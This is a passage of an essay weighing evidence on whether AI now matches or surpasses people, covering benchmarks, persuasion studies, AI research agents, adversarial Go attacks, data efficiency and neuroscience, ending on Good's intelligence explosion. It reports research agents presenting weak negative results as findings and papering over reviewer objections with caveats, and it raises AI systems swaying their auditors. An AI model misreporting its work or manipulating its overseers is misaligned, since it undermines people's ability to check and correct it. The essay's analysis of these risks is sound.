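Access to earlier work mattered more than extra reasoning. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra did better in the adapter with no reasoning effort than in the standard harness with maximum effort. TNW also admits that its early coverage compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% that an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored in the standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% in that same harness. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*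 (2026) had described how much the same features helped GPT-5.6 Sol.

The standard harness is better for comparing models, but the adapter is arguably fairer for comparing a model with people, because people remember what they did a minute ago. With the adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The baseline leaves out people who never finished a level, so it is slightly harder to beat than the typical person.

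ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is an AGI. Unlike most situations at work or at home, each of these games has a fixed goal, and the same action always has the same effect.

### Mathematics problems with definite answers

FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level problems that mathematicians wrote for Epoch AI. Each problem has a definite answer, so a computer can check solutions. In July 2025 the best model solved about 5% of them. In September 2026 OpenAI reported that Astra scored 98%, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated, meaning it can no longer distinguish between the best models.

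The human baseline in this comparison is much less reliable than the one in ARC-AGI-3. In 2025 Epoch AI gave eight teams of mathematicians and strong students four and a half hours to work on 23 problems from the easier tiers. The average team solved about 19%. More time would have helped, and nobody is an expert in all the fields the problems cover.

Astra can therefore almost certainly solve more of these problems than any one person could in an afternoon. But every problem had an author who knew how to solve it, so even a perfect score would not show that a machine can do mathematics that no person can. Better evidence comes from problems nobody had solved, such as the ten for which OpenAI released Astra's machine-checked results in August.

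### Changing people's minds

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with almost 19,000 conversations. In the first, people in the UK rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, chatted in writing with a human or an AI persuader for about 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted about something unrelated to politics.

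To find people who could beat the AI, the researchers held a tournament with 1,154 contestants and invited roughly the best tenth. They also recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, who chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. In a second experiment, 43 of the debaters returned after training with a tool that showed them what the AI would have said at any point in their earlier conversations.

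| Human persuaders | Their effect, in points, compared with the control group | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best tournament contestants | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated the effect of each of 275 people, and even the best was four points behind the AI. In another experiment, AI raised more than three times as much money for Save the Children as professional canvassers did.

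The AI's advantage came largely from how much it wrote. Debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI wrote 294 words almost at once. When the researchers made the AI write about as briefly and slowly as a debater, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. In Bostrom's terms, this looks more like an advantage in speed than in quality of thinking.

The gap may also depend on typing. At an ordinary speaking rate of about 150 words a minute, a debater could say nearly 240 words in 95 seconds, so the gap might be much smaller in a spoken conversation. The experiments measured whether people changed their minds, not whether they were right to do so.

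### Open-ended research

Success is often harder to measure in research than in persuasion. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested AI on the central questions of two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not yet made public. They gave each question to an agent, an AI system that carries out long tasks by itself, running on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.8. The agent had six days, $3,000 of model use and computers for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agents' papers as they would grade conference submissions.

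The agents did all the engineering without help, but the authors scored the agents' papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents started with ideas much like the authors' own, dismissed them after testing them on small or artificial datasets, and presented the weak negative results as findings. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half their budget unspent.

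The agents also had to send their drafts to AI reviewers, which never recommended acceptance and raised many of the problems the authors later noticed. The agents responded by adding caveats instead of changing their approach, so the system detected faults that it did not fix.

This is a small study, and the graders knew that a machine had written the papers. The authors had also worked on their questions for months, and nobody gave human researchers the same six days. A rerun of one question with GPT-5.6 Sol had similar results, but Astra was released later. Even so, Kirgis and colleagues describe the papers as unambiguously poor, and bias alone is unlikely to explain scores that low.

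AI-written papers have passed ordinary peer review, but that is weaker evidence than it seems. When NeurIPS had two committees review the same submissions, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of them. A developer can also submit many papers and report only the successes. If each paper has a 10% chance of acceptance, a developer who submits 20 has an 88% chance of getting at least one accepted.

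### Attempts to list every ability

Testing one skill at a time can miss abilities nobody thought to test. Hendrycks and colleagues tried to avoid this by taking the ten abilities they tested from a standard psychological theory. The table gives their scores out of ten for two OpenAI models, GPT-4 (2023) and GPT-5 (2025).

| Ability | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
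| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving memories accurately | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

Full marks represent the performance of a highly proficient, well-educated adult, so the table cannot show how far a model exceeds people at anything. The table is also out of date. For example, GPT-5 got no points for working out unstated rules from feedback, but Astra does well on ARC-AGI-3, which requires something very similar.

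Hendrycks and colleagues warn that the total can mislead, because a system could score 90% and still be unable to remember anything new. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) proposes an alternative to their plain average. The choice of formula can greatly change the total. One of GPT-5's ten scores is zero, so its total would also be zero under a geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores together and takes the tenth root.

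Strengths can also hide weaknesses. A model that looks facts up on the internet may seem to have a good memory for them. Whether this matters depends on the purpose of the test. An employer may not mind where an answer came from, but someone who wants to predict how the model would perform without the internet needs to know.

Google DeepMind's newer framework, by Burnell and colleagues, would compare machines with people, which the table does not do. But the paper profiles only imaginary systems, and Burnell and colleagues say that good tests are largely missing for attention, learning, social cognition and metacognition (keeping track of one's own thinking). People might still be ahead in those areas, so the lack of tests could make machines' abilities look more complete than they are.

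The two inventories treat physical skill differently. Burnell and colleagues group movement with speech, writing and the control of computers in one faculty. Hendrycks and colleagues leave out movement and touch because they want to measure only mental abilities. That is reasonable for a definition of AGI, but a reader who takes "every way" literally would want to include them.

### Has human-level intelligence already arrived?

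In a February 2026 Nature comment titled *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues answered yes. They used a common definition of general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can do. They argued that we judge other people's intelligence by what they say and do, without looking inside their heads, and should judge machines the same way.

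Erika Johnson of the University of California, San Diego describes the three levels of evidence that Chen and colleagues use. The first is ordinary conversation and literacy, including Turing's test, in which a judge chats with a machine and a person and tries to tell them apart. Judges took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time. The second is expert performance, such as winning a gold medal in an olympiad. The third is revolutionary scientific discovery, which Chen and colleagues do not require because very few people achieve it.

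In the comments on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, the philosopher Tim Maudlin objects that behaviour is not enough to show intelligence. He imagines an enormous table that lists a good reply to every possible typed conversation. A machine that only looked up replies would pass any typed test, yet nobody would call it intelligent. When a person answers well, he says, our knowledge that a human brain produced the answer is relevant evidence. His argument is strong if the question is what intelligence *is*, but it matters less for superintelligence in Bostrom's sense, which depends on performance.

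Daniel Story, also writing on Daily Nous, thinks Chen and colleagues shift their definition of general intelligence. They start with the tasks people can do, but when critics say a general intelligence needs a body, they reply that using people as the standard is biased. Dropping the tasks that involve movement makes it easier for a machine to qualify. *Turing cycles* (2026) criticizes a similar shift between "general intelligence" and "AGI".

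Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus object in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that benchmarks measure narrow skills under controlled conditions and that developers often train for them. They cite a study in which language models and people judged how reliable news sources were. The two groups often reached the same verdicts, but when the evidence was thin or mixed, only the people became less confident. They also say that current systems do not reliably handle new situations. Astra's later success at unfamiliar puzzles weakens this claim, but the research experiment supports their view that models struggle with long, loosely defined work.

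Part of the dispute is about what standard to use. Todd notes in *Do we already have AGI?* that the 2025 update of DeepMind's "Levels of AGI", which ranks machines against skilled adults, rates current systems as "emerging" but not yet "competent" AGI. Even if Chen and colleagues are right by their own standard, superintelligence may be no closer, because a machine can do most human tasks acceptably and still be worse than a good professional at many of them.

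### A superhuman Go program that amateurs can beat

KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs, learned mainly by playing against itself and is far better than any human professional in ordinary games. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained another program to look for KataGo's weaknesses by playing repeatedly against a fixed copy. Their program won more than 97% of its games, even when KataGo searched deeply enough to play at a superhuman level.

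The attacking program is weak enough at Go that ordinary amateurs can beat it. But it beats KataGo by letting KataGo surround a small group of its stones, then gradually surrounding the ring that KataGo has formed. KataGo treats the ring as safe until it is too late to save it. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of the researchers, learned this trick and used it to win 14 of 15 games against a KataGo-based program without computer help during play.

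A human champion might fall for this once or twice, but would then learn to watch for it. KataGo does not learn between games, so its developers had to retrain it. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng and colleagues tested three repairs: training the program on examples of the trick, alternating many rounds of attack and retraining, and using a different type of network. The repairs helped against known attacks, but newly trained attackers still won most of their games against every repaired program.

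KataGo played worse than a beginner in a class of positions, a weakness that its average record did not show. People had played against such programs for years without noticing it. People have blind spots too, but nobody can look for them by playing millions of practice games against an unchanging copy of a human champion, as anyone can with a copy of a widely available program.

### What can a test show without a theory of intelligence?

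Suppose a machine does worse than people on an unknown share p of the tasks in a large pool. If we pick 300 tasks at random, the chance that it does worse on none of them is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. That chance is about 4.9% if p is 1%, and lower if p is higher. So if the machine does at least as well as people on all 300 tasks, we can say with 95% confidence that it does worse on no more than about 1% of the pool.

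In general, if a machine completes n tasks without a loss, the estimated upper limit on its loss rate is roughly 3/n. To show that it loses at most one task in a million, we would need about three million tasks without a loss. The limit never reaches zero, however many tasks we test, so sampling can never show that a machine is better at everything.

The tasks also have to be independent. If the 300 questions are 30 questions, each repeated with ten sets of names and numbers, a machine that can answer one version can probably answer the others. The test then provides little more evidence than 30 tasks would, and the limit rises to about 10%.

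A bigger problem is that the limit applies only to the pool. If testers had picked 300 games at random from KataGo's games against professionals, it would probably have won all of them. That result would have been correct for games of that kind, but it would not have predicted how KataGo would do against someone who knew the trick. Opponents choose positions that suit them, and new situations also arise by accident when people use a machine in ways its testers did not expect.

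With a good theory, we can use test results to predict what will happen in cases we haven't tested. An engineer who understands how steel bends can drive a 40-tonne lorry over a bridge and conclude that a 20-tonne lorry can cross safely too. We have no comparable theory for language models, and a model that solves a hard problem may fail at one that looks easier to us.

We know from experience that someone who passes a difficult law exam can nearly always follow a simple conversation, because human abilities tend to come together. In *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) call the mistake of applying such expectations to machines the "ascription fallacy". Their main example is Centaur, a language model that other researchers trained on more than ten million human decisions from psychological experiments. Centaur predicts human choices well, but Da Pelo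 and colleagues found that models without this training could do about as well on one important task. Good predictions are therefore weak evidence that Centaur thinks like a person.

Researchers can build a machine without a theory of intelligence, but the lack of one limits what they can know about it. They can show that it beats humans on a particular set of tasks, and if it loses on even one task, it is not better at everything. To be confident that it would also win at a new kind of task, they need to test it on such tasks or understand something about how it works.

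### Who can judge a superhuman answer?

All of this assumes that someone can tell who did better. That is easy in Go, where a beginner who doesn't understand the moves can still count the score at the end.

In some fields, checking an answer is much easier than finding it. To find two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,051, you could divide 8,051 by each prime number in turn until one divides it evenly, which happens at the 23rd prime, 83. Checking that 83 × 97 is 8,051 takes only one multiplication. With numbers hundreds of digits long, a computer can still do the multiplication in a moment, but finding the factors may be beyond any existing computer.

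Mathematical proofs are similar, because Lean can confirm a formal proof that no mathematician could have found or can easily follow. But somebody still has to check that the formal statement means what it should. If a definition accidentally describes objects that cannot exist, any claim about all of those objects is true, and the proof is correct but worthless. Lean also can't test whether a theorem is interesting, and the authors who graded the agents' research papers complained about this kind of problem.

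Even problems with short answers can contain errors when they are hard enough. In June 2026 Epoch AI published a corrected version of FrontierMath after finding errors in 42% of its problems, although experts had written them. A machine that outperforms the experts who wrote a test will lose marks for correct answers wherever the answer key is wrong.

Experiments can settle other cases. Hackenburg and colleagues tested the AI's persuasiveness by comparing how far people's opinions moved, so they did not need to be more persuasive than the AI themselves. Doctors can similarly test a treatment they do not understand by seeing which patients recover. This works for any ability with a measurable effect, but it can be slow because some effects take decades to appear.

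Abilities are hardest to test when the only measure is an expert's opinion. Kirgis and colleagues chose the best judges available, people who had spent months on the same question. These judges could recognise bad work with confidence. But if an agent had written something far beyond their understanding, they might have mistaken it for nonsense. They might also have praised a paper that only looked brilliant.

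A second AI system could help judges by looking for mistakes in the first one's answer and explaining them. The judges would then evaluate only the disputed points, which may be much easier than evaluating the whole answer. But the persuasion experiments give reason for caution. Hackenburg and colleagues mention the danger that AI systems could sway the people who audit them. If a machine is better than world-champion debaters at changing people's minds, a judge's approval may reflect how well it argues rather than whether it is right.

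## Would the remaining gaps close without better brain science?

People still have four advantages over machines that may come from the way brains work. They learn from little data, they keep learning without losing old skills, their brains run on about 20 watts, and they are good with their hands. If machines can match these strengths only by borrowing from the brain, our incomplete understanding of it could still limit them.

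### How much language does a child need?

A child hears fewer than 100 million words by age 13, according to *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (2024). Meta trained its language model Llama 3.1 on about 15 trillion tokens (fragments of text), or roughly 11 trillion words, which is over 100,000 times as many.

The BabyLM Challenge, a yearly competition that began in 2023, tests how well a language model can learn from about as many words as a child encounters. Competitors train a model on at most 100 million words, or 10 million in a smaller track. The main grammar test, BLiMP, consists of 67,000 pairs of sentences, such as "The dogs bark" and "The dogs barks". A model gets a pair right if it gives the correct sentence a higher probability, so guessing would score 50%.

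| Test-taker | Score on BLiMP |
|---|---|
| GPT-2 (an older design), trained on 100 million words | 75% |
| GPT-BERT (the 2024 winner), trained on 10 million words | 81% |
| GPT-BERT, trained on 100 million words | 86% |
| One person, on average | About 89% |
| Twenty people's combined judgment | 96% |

GPT-BERT scores close to a single person but ten points below the group. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) suggests that the group may be the more accurate standard, because each person judged only 335 pairs. It concludes that no model trained on 100 million words or fewer consistently reaches the human level in grammar. Models do even worse on rare constructions, and GPT-2 models barely beat chance at recognising well-formed questions. By the age of five, after hearing about 50 million words, children process grammar much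 as adults do.

More training data would not raise the BLiMP score much. Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025) report in *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* that some BabyLM models do about as well on BLiMP as a Llama model with 70 billion weights. The small models' main weaknesses are knowledge and flexibility. They score close to chance on a test of basic facts about the world, and they can't reliably learn a new task from a few examples in a prompt. Charpentier and colleagues cite evidence that the parts of a network that learn from such examples form only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training.

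### Does it help to train a model like a child?

Bazin and colleagues found no consistent benefit from training language models on speech addressed to children. In one comparison, GPT-2 models trained on 4.3 million words of conversation with children got the same score on BLiMP, a grammar test, as models trained on Wikipedia. If children learn quickly because of what they hear, the models trained on those conversations should have done better.

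Other attempts to imitate how children learn have also disappointed. Many competitors gave their models easy sentences before harder ones, but this did not reliably help when people chose the order. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) reports that no model that learned by interacting with a teacher beat the best text-only models, and no competitor's model trained on pictures and text beat the organisers' own. *Dialogue Is Not Enough to Make a Communicative BabyLM* (2025) describes a model trained on dialogue and then rewarded for communicating well. The best version scored 56% on BLiMP, compared with 72% for the standard model.

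The methods that worked came mostly from engineering. GPT-BERT, for example, learns both to predict the next word and to fill in missing words. However, a participant writing in The Transmitter's *The BabyLM Challenge* (2025) thinks that some inspiration from how people acquire language can improve learning. Wilcox (2025), reviewing the first competition, concludes that models can learn robust grammar from a human-sized dataset, but not yet in a way that plausibly resembles human learning.

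These failures are weak evidence that childhood doesn't matter, because the imitations were crude. A captioned photograph is a poor substitute for a parent pointing at a dog, and Charpentier and colleagues acknowledge that their way of supplying images may have held the models back. But engineering has not clearly closed the gap either. In 2025, no new entry in the 100-million-word track beat the organisers' baselines, which included GPT-BERT.

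### Is the comparison with children fair?

The word count understates how much text BabyLM models process, because they usually train on the same text several times. The rules now allow about ten passes, so a model may process a billion words in all. Children hear each sentence once, though they may replay some of it in memory.

Comparing only the number of words makes children seem more efficient learners than they are, because they also see, hear and touch things. Yann LeCun estimated in 2024 that a four-year-old's eyes have sent the brain about 50 times as much data as the largest language models had read. Much of this visual data is repetitive, since a kitchen looks almost the same from one second to the next. Blind children also learn to speak, so sight can't be essential for learning language, though other senses may partly make up for its absence.

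Children also choose some of their data. Stanford HAI's essay *The intertwined quest for understanding biological intelligence and creating artificial intelligence* (2018) describes babies who saw one toy seem to pass through a wall and another seem to float. When the babies got the toys, they pushed the first against solid surfaces and dropped the second. They were testing what had surprised them, which is a more efficient way to learn than reading the internet in random order.

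A deeper objection is that a baby's brain is the product of evolution, while a network starts with random weights. On this view, we should compare a model's training with a childhood plus 500 million years of evolution in animals with backbones. But evolution can't have passed on much detailed knowledge. The human genome has about 3 billion letters, each of which can be one of four, so it holds at most 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes, and some of that is needed for the rest of the body. The weights of the largest Llama 3.1 model take up about 810 gigabytes, more than 1,000 times as much.

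So evolution must have given us something compact, such as good learning rules and a useful starting structure. This counts in favour of brain science, because researchers might discover and copy a short set of rules. The compactness also gives engineers some hope of finding equally good rules by trial and error.

### Can engineers reduce the need for data?

In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) trained models on 200 million tokens to study how much the models could improve with unlimited computing power. They used weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero, at up to 30 times the usual strength, and averaged the predictions of several separately trained networks. They estimate that with enough networks, each large enough, this approach would match the standard method while using about a fifth as much data.

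That estimate is an extrapolation, but the researchers also tested a practical version on mathematical text. Their averaged networks did better with 4 billion tokens than the usual method did with 73 billion. Another group trained a population of networks on 100 million tokens and reported needing about one-thirteenth as much data as a standard method. None of these techniques depended on a discovery about the brain.

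Even a thirteenfold saving is small next to a 100,000-fold gap. Some investors think larger savings will require new ideas. GV's *Better Wings*, for example, announces funding for Flapping Airplanes, a new laboratory set up to try approaches that don't rely on scale alone.

However, a machine that can read the internet doesn't need to learn English as efficiently as a child does. The gap matters where data are scarce, as with a disease that only 50 people have. In such cases, a machine that already knows a lot must learn something new quickly, and the ARC-AGI-3 games test this better than BabyLM does. GPT-6 Astra's results on those games suggest that the gap in learning a new puzzle closed during 2026, at least for small games with fixed rules, while the gap in learning from scratch is still very large.

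### Learning without forgetting

In 1989 the psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen trained a small neural network to add one to other numbers, then to add two. As it learned the second set of sums, it lost the ability to do the first. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. It happens because the same weights store both skills, so changes that help with the new one can ruin the old one.

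Developers of language models avoid the problem by training on all the data together and then freezing the weights. The finished model can use what you told it earlier in a conversation, but its weights don't change, which is why GPT-5 scored zero for storing new memories.

Engineers have narrowed the gap by storing information outside a model's weights, for example in notes or in the saved reasoning that helped Astra with the ARC-AGI-3 games. But notes preserve facts better than skills. A trainee surgeon who reads perfect notes about stitching before each operation will still stitch worse than one who has learned it through practice.

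Other researchers have tried to make the weights more stable. Stanford HAI describes artificial synapses that are more complex than a single number. One such method records how much each weight mattered for earlier tasks and makes the important ones harder to change. Brain research inspired this idea, since biological synapses contain hundreds of kinds of molecules and can stabilise after learning.

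Work in 2025 drew on both traditions. Researchers at MIT compared training methods and found that networks forget less when they learn a new task from rewards for their own attempts than when they learn it from examples. Google researchers proposed "nested learning", in which different parts of a network change at different speeds, and compared it to the way brains form memories. They tested it on fairly small models. Neither group showed that a machine could learn a trade over several years on the job, as an apprentice does. This gap therefore remains wide, and it is the one where ideas from neuroscience look most useful.

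### Does the brain's 20 watts matter?

A brain that runs on 20 watts uses about 3.5 megawatt-hours in its first 20 years. Meta reported that training the largest Llama 3.1 model took about 31 million hours on chips that draw up to 700 watts each. At full power, the chips would use about 21,600 megawatt-hours, or about 6,000 times as much as the brain, not counting cooling.

But Meta trained the model once, and any number of copies can use the result, while every person has to learn from the beginning. A brain can also use more energy than a model on a single task. Google reported in August 2025 that a typical text request to its Gemini assistant used 0.24 watt-hours, 33 times less than a year earlier. A brain uses that much in 43 seconds. If a person took ten minutes to write an equally good reply, her brain would use about 14 times as much energy as Gemini.

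The figure is Google's own and leaves out training, and a model that works on a hard problem for hours uses far more. Still, it suggests that the gap has closed or even reversed for short written answers. Google credited better software, more efficient models and better chips, not neuroscience.

Brains still use far less energy than AI to learn and adapt over a lifetime. Toyoizumi, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *Looking to the brain to improve energy efficiency of AI*, put the difference at orders of magnitude and propose biological principles that AI developers could follow. One of them, explained in an essay from Stanford HAI, is that each step in a brain is only as reliable as it needs to be, whereas a digital computer uses extra energy to make every step extremely reliable. Brains also save energy by sending signals quickly only when they need to. A chemical signal drifting slowly across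 the tiny gap between two neurons uses about 2 femtojoules (quadrillionths of a joule), while a signal that has to travel a centimetre quickly uses around 6,000.

In 2023, IBM presented NorthPole, a chip that loosely copies the brain by placing memory beside the circuits that calculate. In IBM's tests, it used about one twenty-fifth as much energy to recognise images as a graphics chip of a similar generation.

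The usual definitions of superintelligence don't limit how much electricity the machine can use. A computer that draws 20 megawatts uses as much power as a million brains, but at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour its electricity costs $2,000 an hour. A drug company would pay that for a machine that could do the work of a research institute. Inefficiency would be a bigger problem for a robot that has to carry its own battery.

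### Moravec's paradox and the robots of 2026

In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that computers could play checkers and do intelligence tests as well as adults, but could not see or move as well as a one-year-old. He attributed this to evolution, which had refined seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years and abstract reasoning for far less time. We find the older skills easy because our brains perform them without our noticing.

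The neuroscientist James DiCarlo compares intelligence to a skyscraper in his 2018 MIT School of Science article, *To advance artificial intelligence, reverse-engineer the brain*. In his comparison, logical reasoning is on the visible floors above the street, while abilities such as recognising a friend or following one voice at a party are in the basement, without which the building would collapse.

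Robots in 2026 only partly fit this pattern. A robot beat the human half-marathon record in April, but robots' hands have improved more slowly. At the end of 2025, the winner of the BEHAVIOR Challenge, which sets 50 household jobs in simulated homes, scored only 26%. In November 2025, the company Physical Intelligence reported that letting its robots learn from their own attempts had more than doubled their speed at some difficult jobs, such as making espresso.

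Robots learned to run before they learned to fold shirts, and the availability of practice explains that order better than the age of each skill. Animals have been running for hundreds of millions of years, while skilled work with tools is only a few million years old, so folding should have come first if older skills were harder to build. Engineers can simulate a leg hitting a road quite accurately, so a robot can fall over millions of times in simulation before it takes a real step. Cloth and soft fruit are much harder to simulate, and there is no internet-scale collection of recorded touch to learn from. A human hand has about 17,000 touch sensors, while many robot hands have few or none.

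The paradox may also partly reflect which examples people remember. People are surprised that computers easily multiply large numbers, which we find hard, but they tend to overlook the many tasks that are hard for both computers and people, such as forecasting next year's share prices.

Better simulations, better sensors and more practice might be enough to close the gap in dexterity. But perhaps people need less practice than robots because their brains learn movement in a better way. In that case robots will remain slow to learn jobs that engineers can't simulate, and brain research could help.

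### What has neuroscience given AI so far?

Neuroscience has given AI some of its most important ideas. Around 1960, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found cells in the visual cortex of cats that respond to an edge at a particular angle in a particular place, and others that respond to the same edge anywhere in a small area. In 1980 Kunihiko Fukushima built a neural network with alternating layers modeled on these two kinds of cells. Later researchers developed it into the convolutional network, which detects the same small pattern in any part of an image.

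In 2012 a convolutional network called AlexNet won the ImageNet image-recognition competition with an error rate of about 15%, compared with 26% for the runner-up. DiCarlo presents this as a success for reverse-engineering the brain. But it also depended on graphics chips, over a million labelled photographs and backpropagation, none of which came from brain research. The idea from research on cats' vision was more than 50 years old by then, and making it work took a great deal of engineering.

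Reinforcement learning, or training by reward, owes a debt to experiments on how animals learn. Its classic method, temporal-difference learning, corrects a prediction as soon as a better one is available:

new estimate = old estimate + α × (reward + next estimate − old estimate)

Here α sets how quickly the program learns. Suppose a backgammon program estimates its chance of winning at 50%, then at 70% after the next move. With α at 0.1, it raises its estimate for the earlier position to 52% without waiting for the end of the game. The influence later went the other way too, when neuroscientists found that some dopamine cells in the brain seem to signal this kind of prediction error.

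Stanford HAI lists other ideas that AI took from neuroscience, including memory networks and dropout, a technique that randomly switches off units during training. It traces dropout to the noisiness of real neurons. The inventors' 2014 paper gives a different motivation, the mixing of genes in sexual reproduction. People can easily find a biological precedent for an idea after it has worked, so such lists probably exaggerate how much engineers needed neuroscience.

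Nearly all modern AI is based on backpropagation, a method for deciding which connections in a network to change after a mistake. It works even though, according to Stanford HAI, it is unclear how brains solve the same problem.

Brain science has helped AI, but the useful discoveries explained only part of how the brain works. Hubel and Wiesel, for example, could not explain how a cat recognises a mouse. If the next advance also comes from neuroscience, it may again need only one good idea about the brain rather than a full understanding.

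### The case for NeuroAI

NeuroAI is research that uses neuroscience to improve AI and AI to study the brain. In 2023 Anthony Zador and many colleagues, including the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, argued in Nature Communications that further progress in AI requires NeuroAI. They proposed an "embodied Turing test", in which an artificial animal has to match a real one. An artificial beaver, for example, would have to build a dam. They reasoned that most of what the brain uses to deal with the world evolved before humans did, so once machines could match animals, human-level intelligence would be a much smaller step.

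Language models have weakened this reasoning since then, because they can solve advanced mathematics problems without first matching the abilities of a beaver. The proposal is still sensible if the goal is a robot that can handle a physical environment such as a river.

Jeff Hawkins, who created the PalmPilot handheld computer and then turned to brain research, leads an open-source project to build AI based on the brain. In Fast Company Middle East's *For truly intelligent AI, we need to mimic the brain’s sensorimotor principles*, he predicts that this kind of AI will replace today's neural networks as the central technology. He argues that a brain learns by moving its sensors and checking whether they detect what it predicted. ChatGPT learns from text, so it can't look at a dog to find out whether dogs are purple. He also thinks systems like ChatGPT can't discover knowledge that isn't already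 implicit in their data.

Hawkins's argument doesn't apply to every neural network, although he is right that reading about cats is no substitute for touching one. AlphaGo Zero tested moves by playing, and AlphaProof tested its proofs with a program that checks them. Both used ordinary neural networks, which engineers can also connect to cameras and robot arms. Hawkins would have to show that his method of learning from movement works better in the same robot, and he admits that his view is not widely held.

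DiCarlo argues more modestly that measurements of the brain can help engineers decide where to look. Many procedures might produce a given ability, but few of them would work. His argument doesn't rule out engineers finding a working procedure without those measurements. He described a race between reverse engineering and "forward engineering that ignores the brain".

Since 2018, engineers who ignore the brain have made more progress than those who draw on brain science. DiCarlo wrote that no artificial system could write poetry or create mathematics, and language models now do both. According to Stanford HAI's essay, training fairly uniform networks from random weights was probably not a feasible way to reach more general, human-like intelligence. Language models are roughly that kind of network, and they have come much further than the essay suggested they would. The biggest gains came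 from the transformer, which researchers designed for translation, and then from scale and from training on results. In mathematics and on unfamiliar puzzles, gaps that looked large in 2025 had almost disappeared by September 2026.

That record is a reason to expect other gaps to close in the same way, but in those cases a computer could easily score millions of attempts. Nobody can do that for a robot's first week in an unfamiliar home or the third year of an apprenticeship.

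### What would count as evidence?

Suppose Hawkins's team and a conventional laboratory trained identical robots, for the same number of hours, to work in kitchens the robots had never seen. If the brain-based robot learned much faster, and lost its lead when the team removed the part taken from neuroscience, that would be strong evidence that brain research helps. The evidence would show that brain research is *necessary* only if conventional laboratories also kept failing for years, despite far more computing power and better simulators.

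The strongest evidence that the gaps can close without better brain science would be a language model trained from scratch on 100 million words that matched people on rare grammar, world knowledge and conversation, as well as on the grammar benchmark BLiMP. A robot that learned one new household job a week for a year and could still do the first one at the end would be equally convincing. Engineers would need to achieve these results without drawing on recent neuroscience. That could be hard to establish, because almost every neural network uses some idea that can be traced back to a study of the brain.

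## Is general intelligence a different kind of advantage from speed or strength?

Cars outran people, but people still designed, steered and stopped them. A machine that thought better than people might take over the designing and steering too.

Some people think general intelligence, the ability to reach many kinds of goals in many kinds of situations, is so unlike speed that machines' past successes are weak evidence about whether they will surpass humans in it. Others think losing our lead in general intelligence would matter more than any earlier loss, because we use that intelligence to make and direct everything else.

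Both could be right, since one is about how likely machines are to overtake us and the other is about what would happen if they did. If the history of cars is a poor guide to whether machines can outthink us, it is also a poor guide to whether we would stay in charge if they did.

*The metaphor/myth of general intelligence*, a 2014 blog post, makes a good case for lowering our estimate of how feasible general intelligence is. AI researchers had hoped for it since the 1950s but had succeeded only in narrow areas such as chess. The post still calls general intelligence possible and the kind of AI most worth worrying about. The evidence for this lower estimate has weakened since 2014, because a single language model can now write programs, prove theorems and argue about politics. These successes are much more relevant than the speed of cars, but they don't show that machines can manage long,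 loosely defined work.

### Gorillas and squirrels

People are the usual example of what general intelligence can do. Wikipedia's *Existential risk from artificial general intelligence* summarises the argument that humans dominate other species because the human brain has distinctive abilities, and that the fate of the mountain gorilla therefore depends on human goodwill. A gorilla is far stronger than a person, but only a little over 1,000 mountain gorillas are left. Their numbers have grown since the 1980s, largely because people chose to protect them.

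Speed only helps a cheetah run, but intelligence let people make up for many abilities they lacked. They built fences, guns and vehicles instead of becoming stronger or faster. People didn't need to beat other animals at every mental task to gain this advantage. Squirrels, for example, can remember where they hid thousands of acorns, but they can't stop people from cutting down their forest.

The gorilla example shows that intelligence can outweigh strength, but not that more intelligent machines would necessarily dominate us. The makers of AI systems build them, choose their training and own the computers they run on, while gorillas never had comparable control over humans.

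### Good's intelligence explosion

No car has ever designed a faster car. I. J. Good's argument from 1965 is that a sufficiently intelligent machine could do the equivalent.

1. An ultraintelligent machine could far surpass the cleverest person at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. Therefore an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.
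4. Those machines could design even better ones, and so on.

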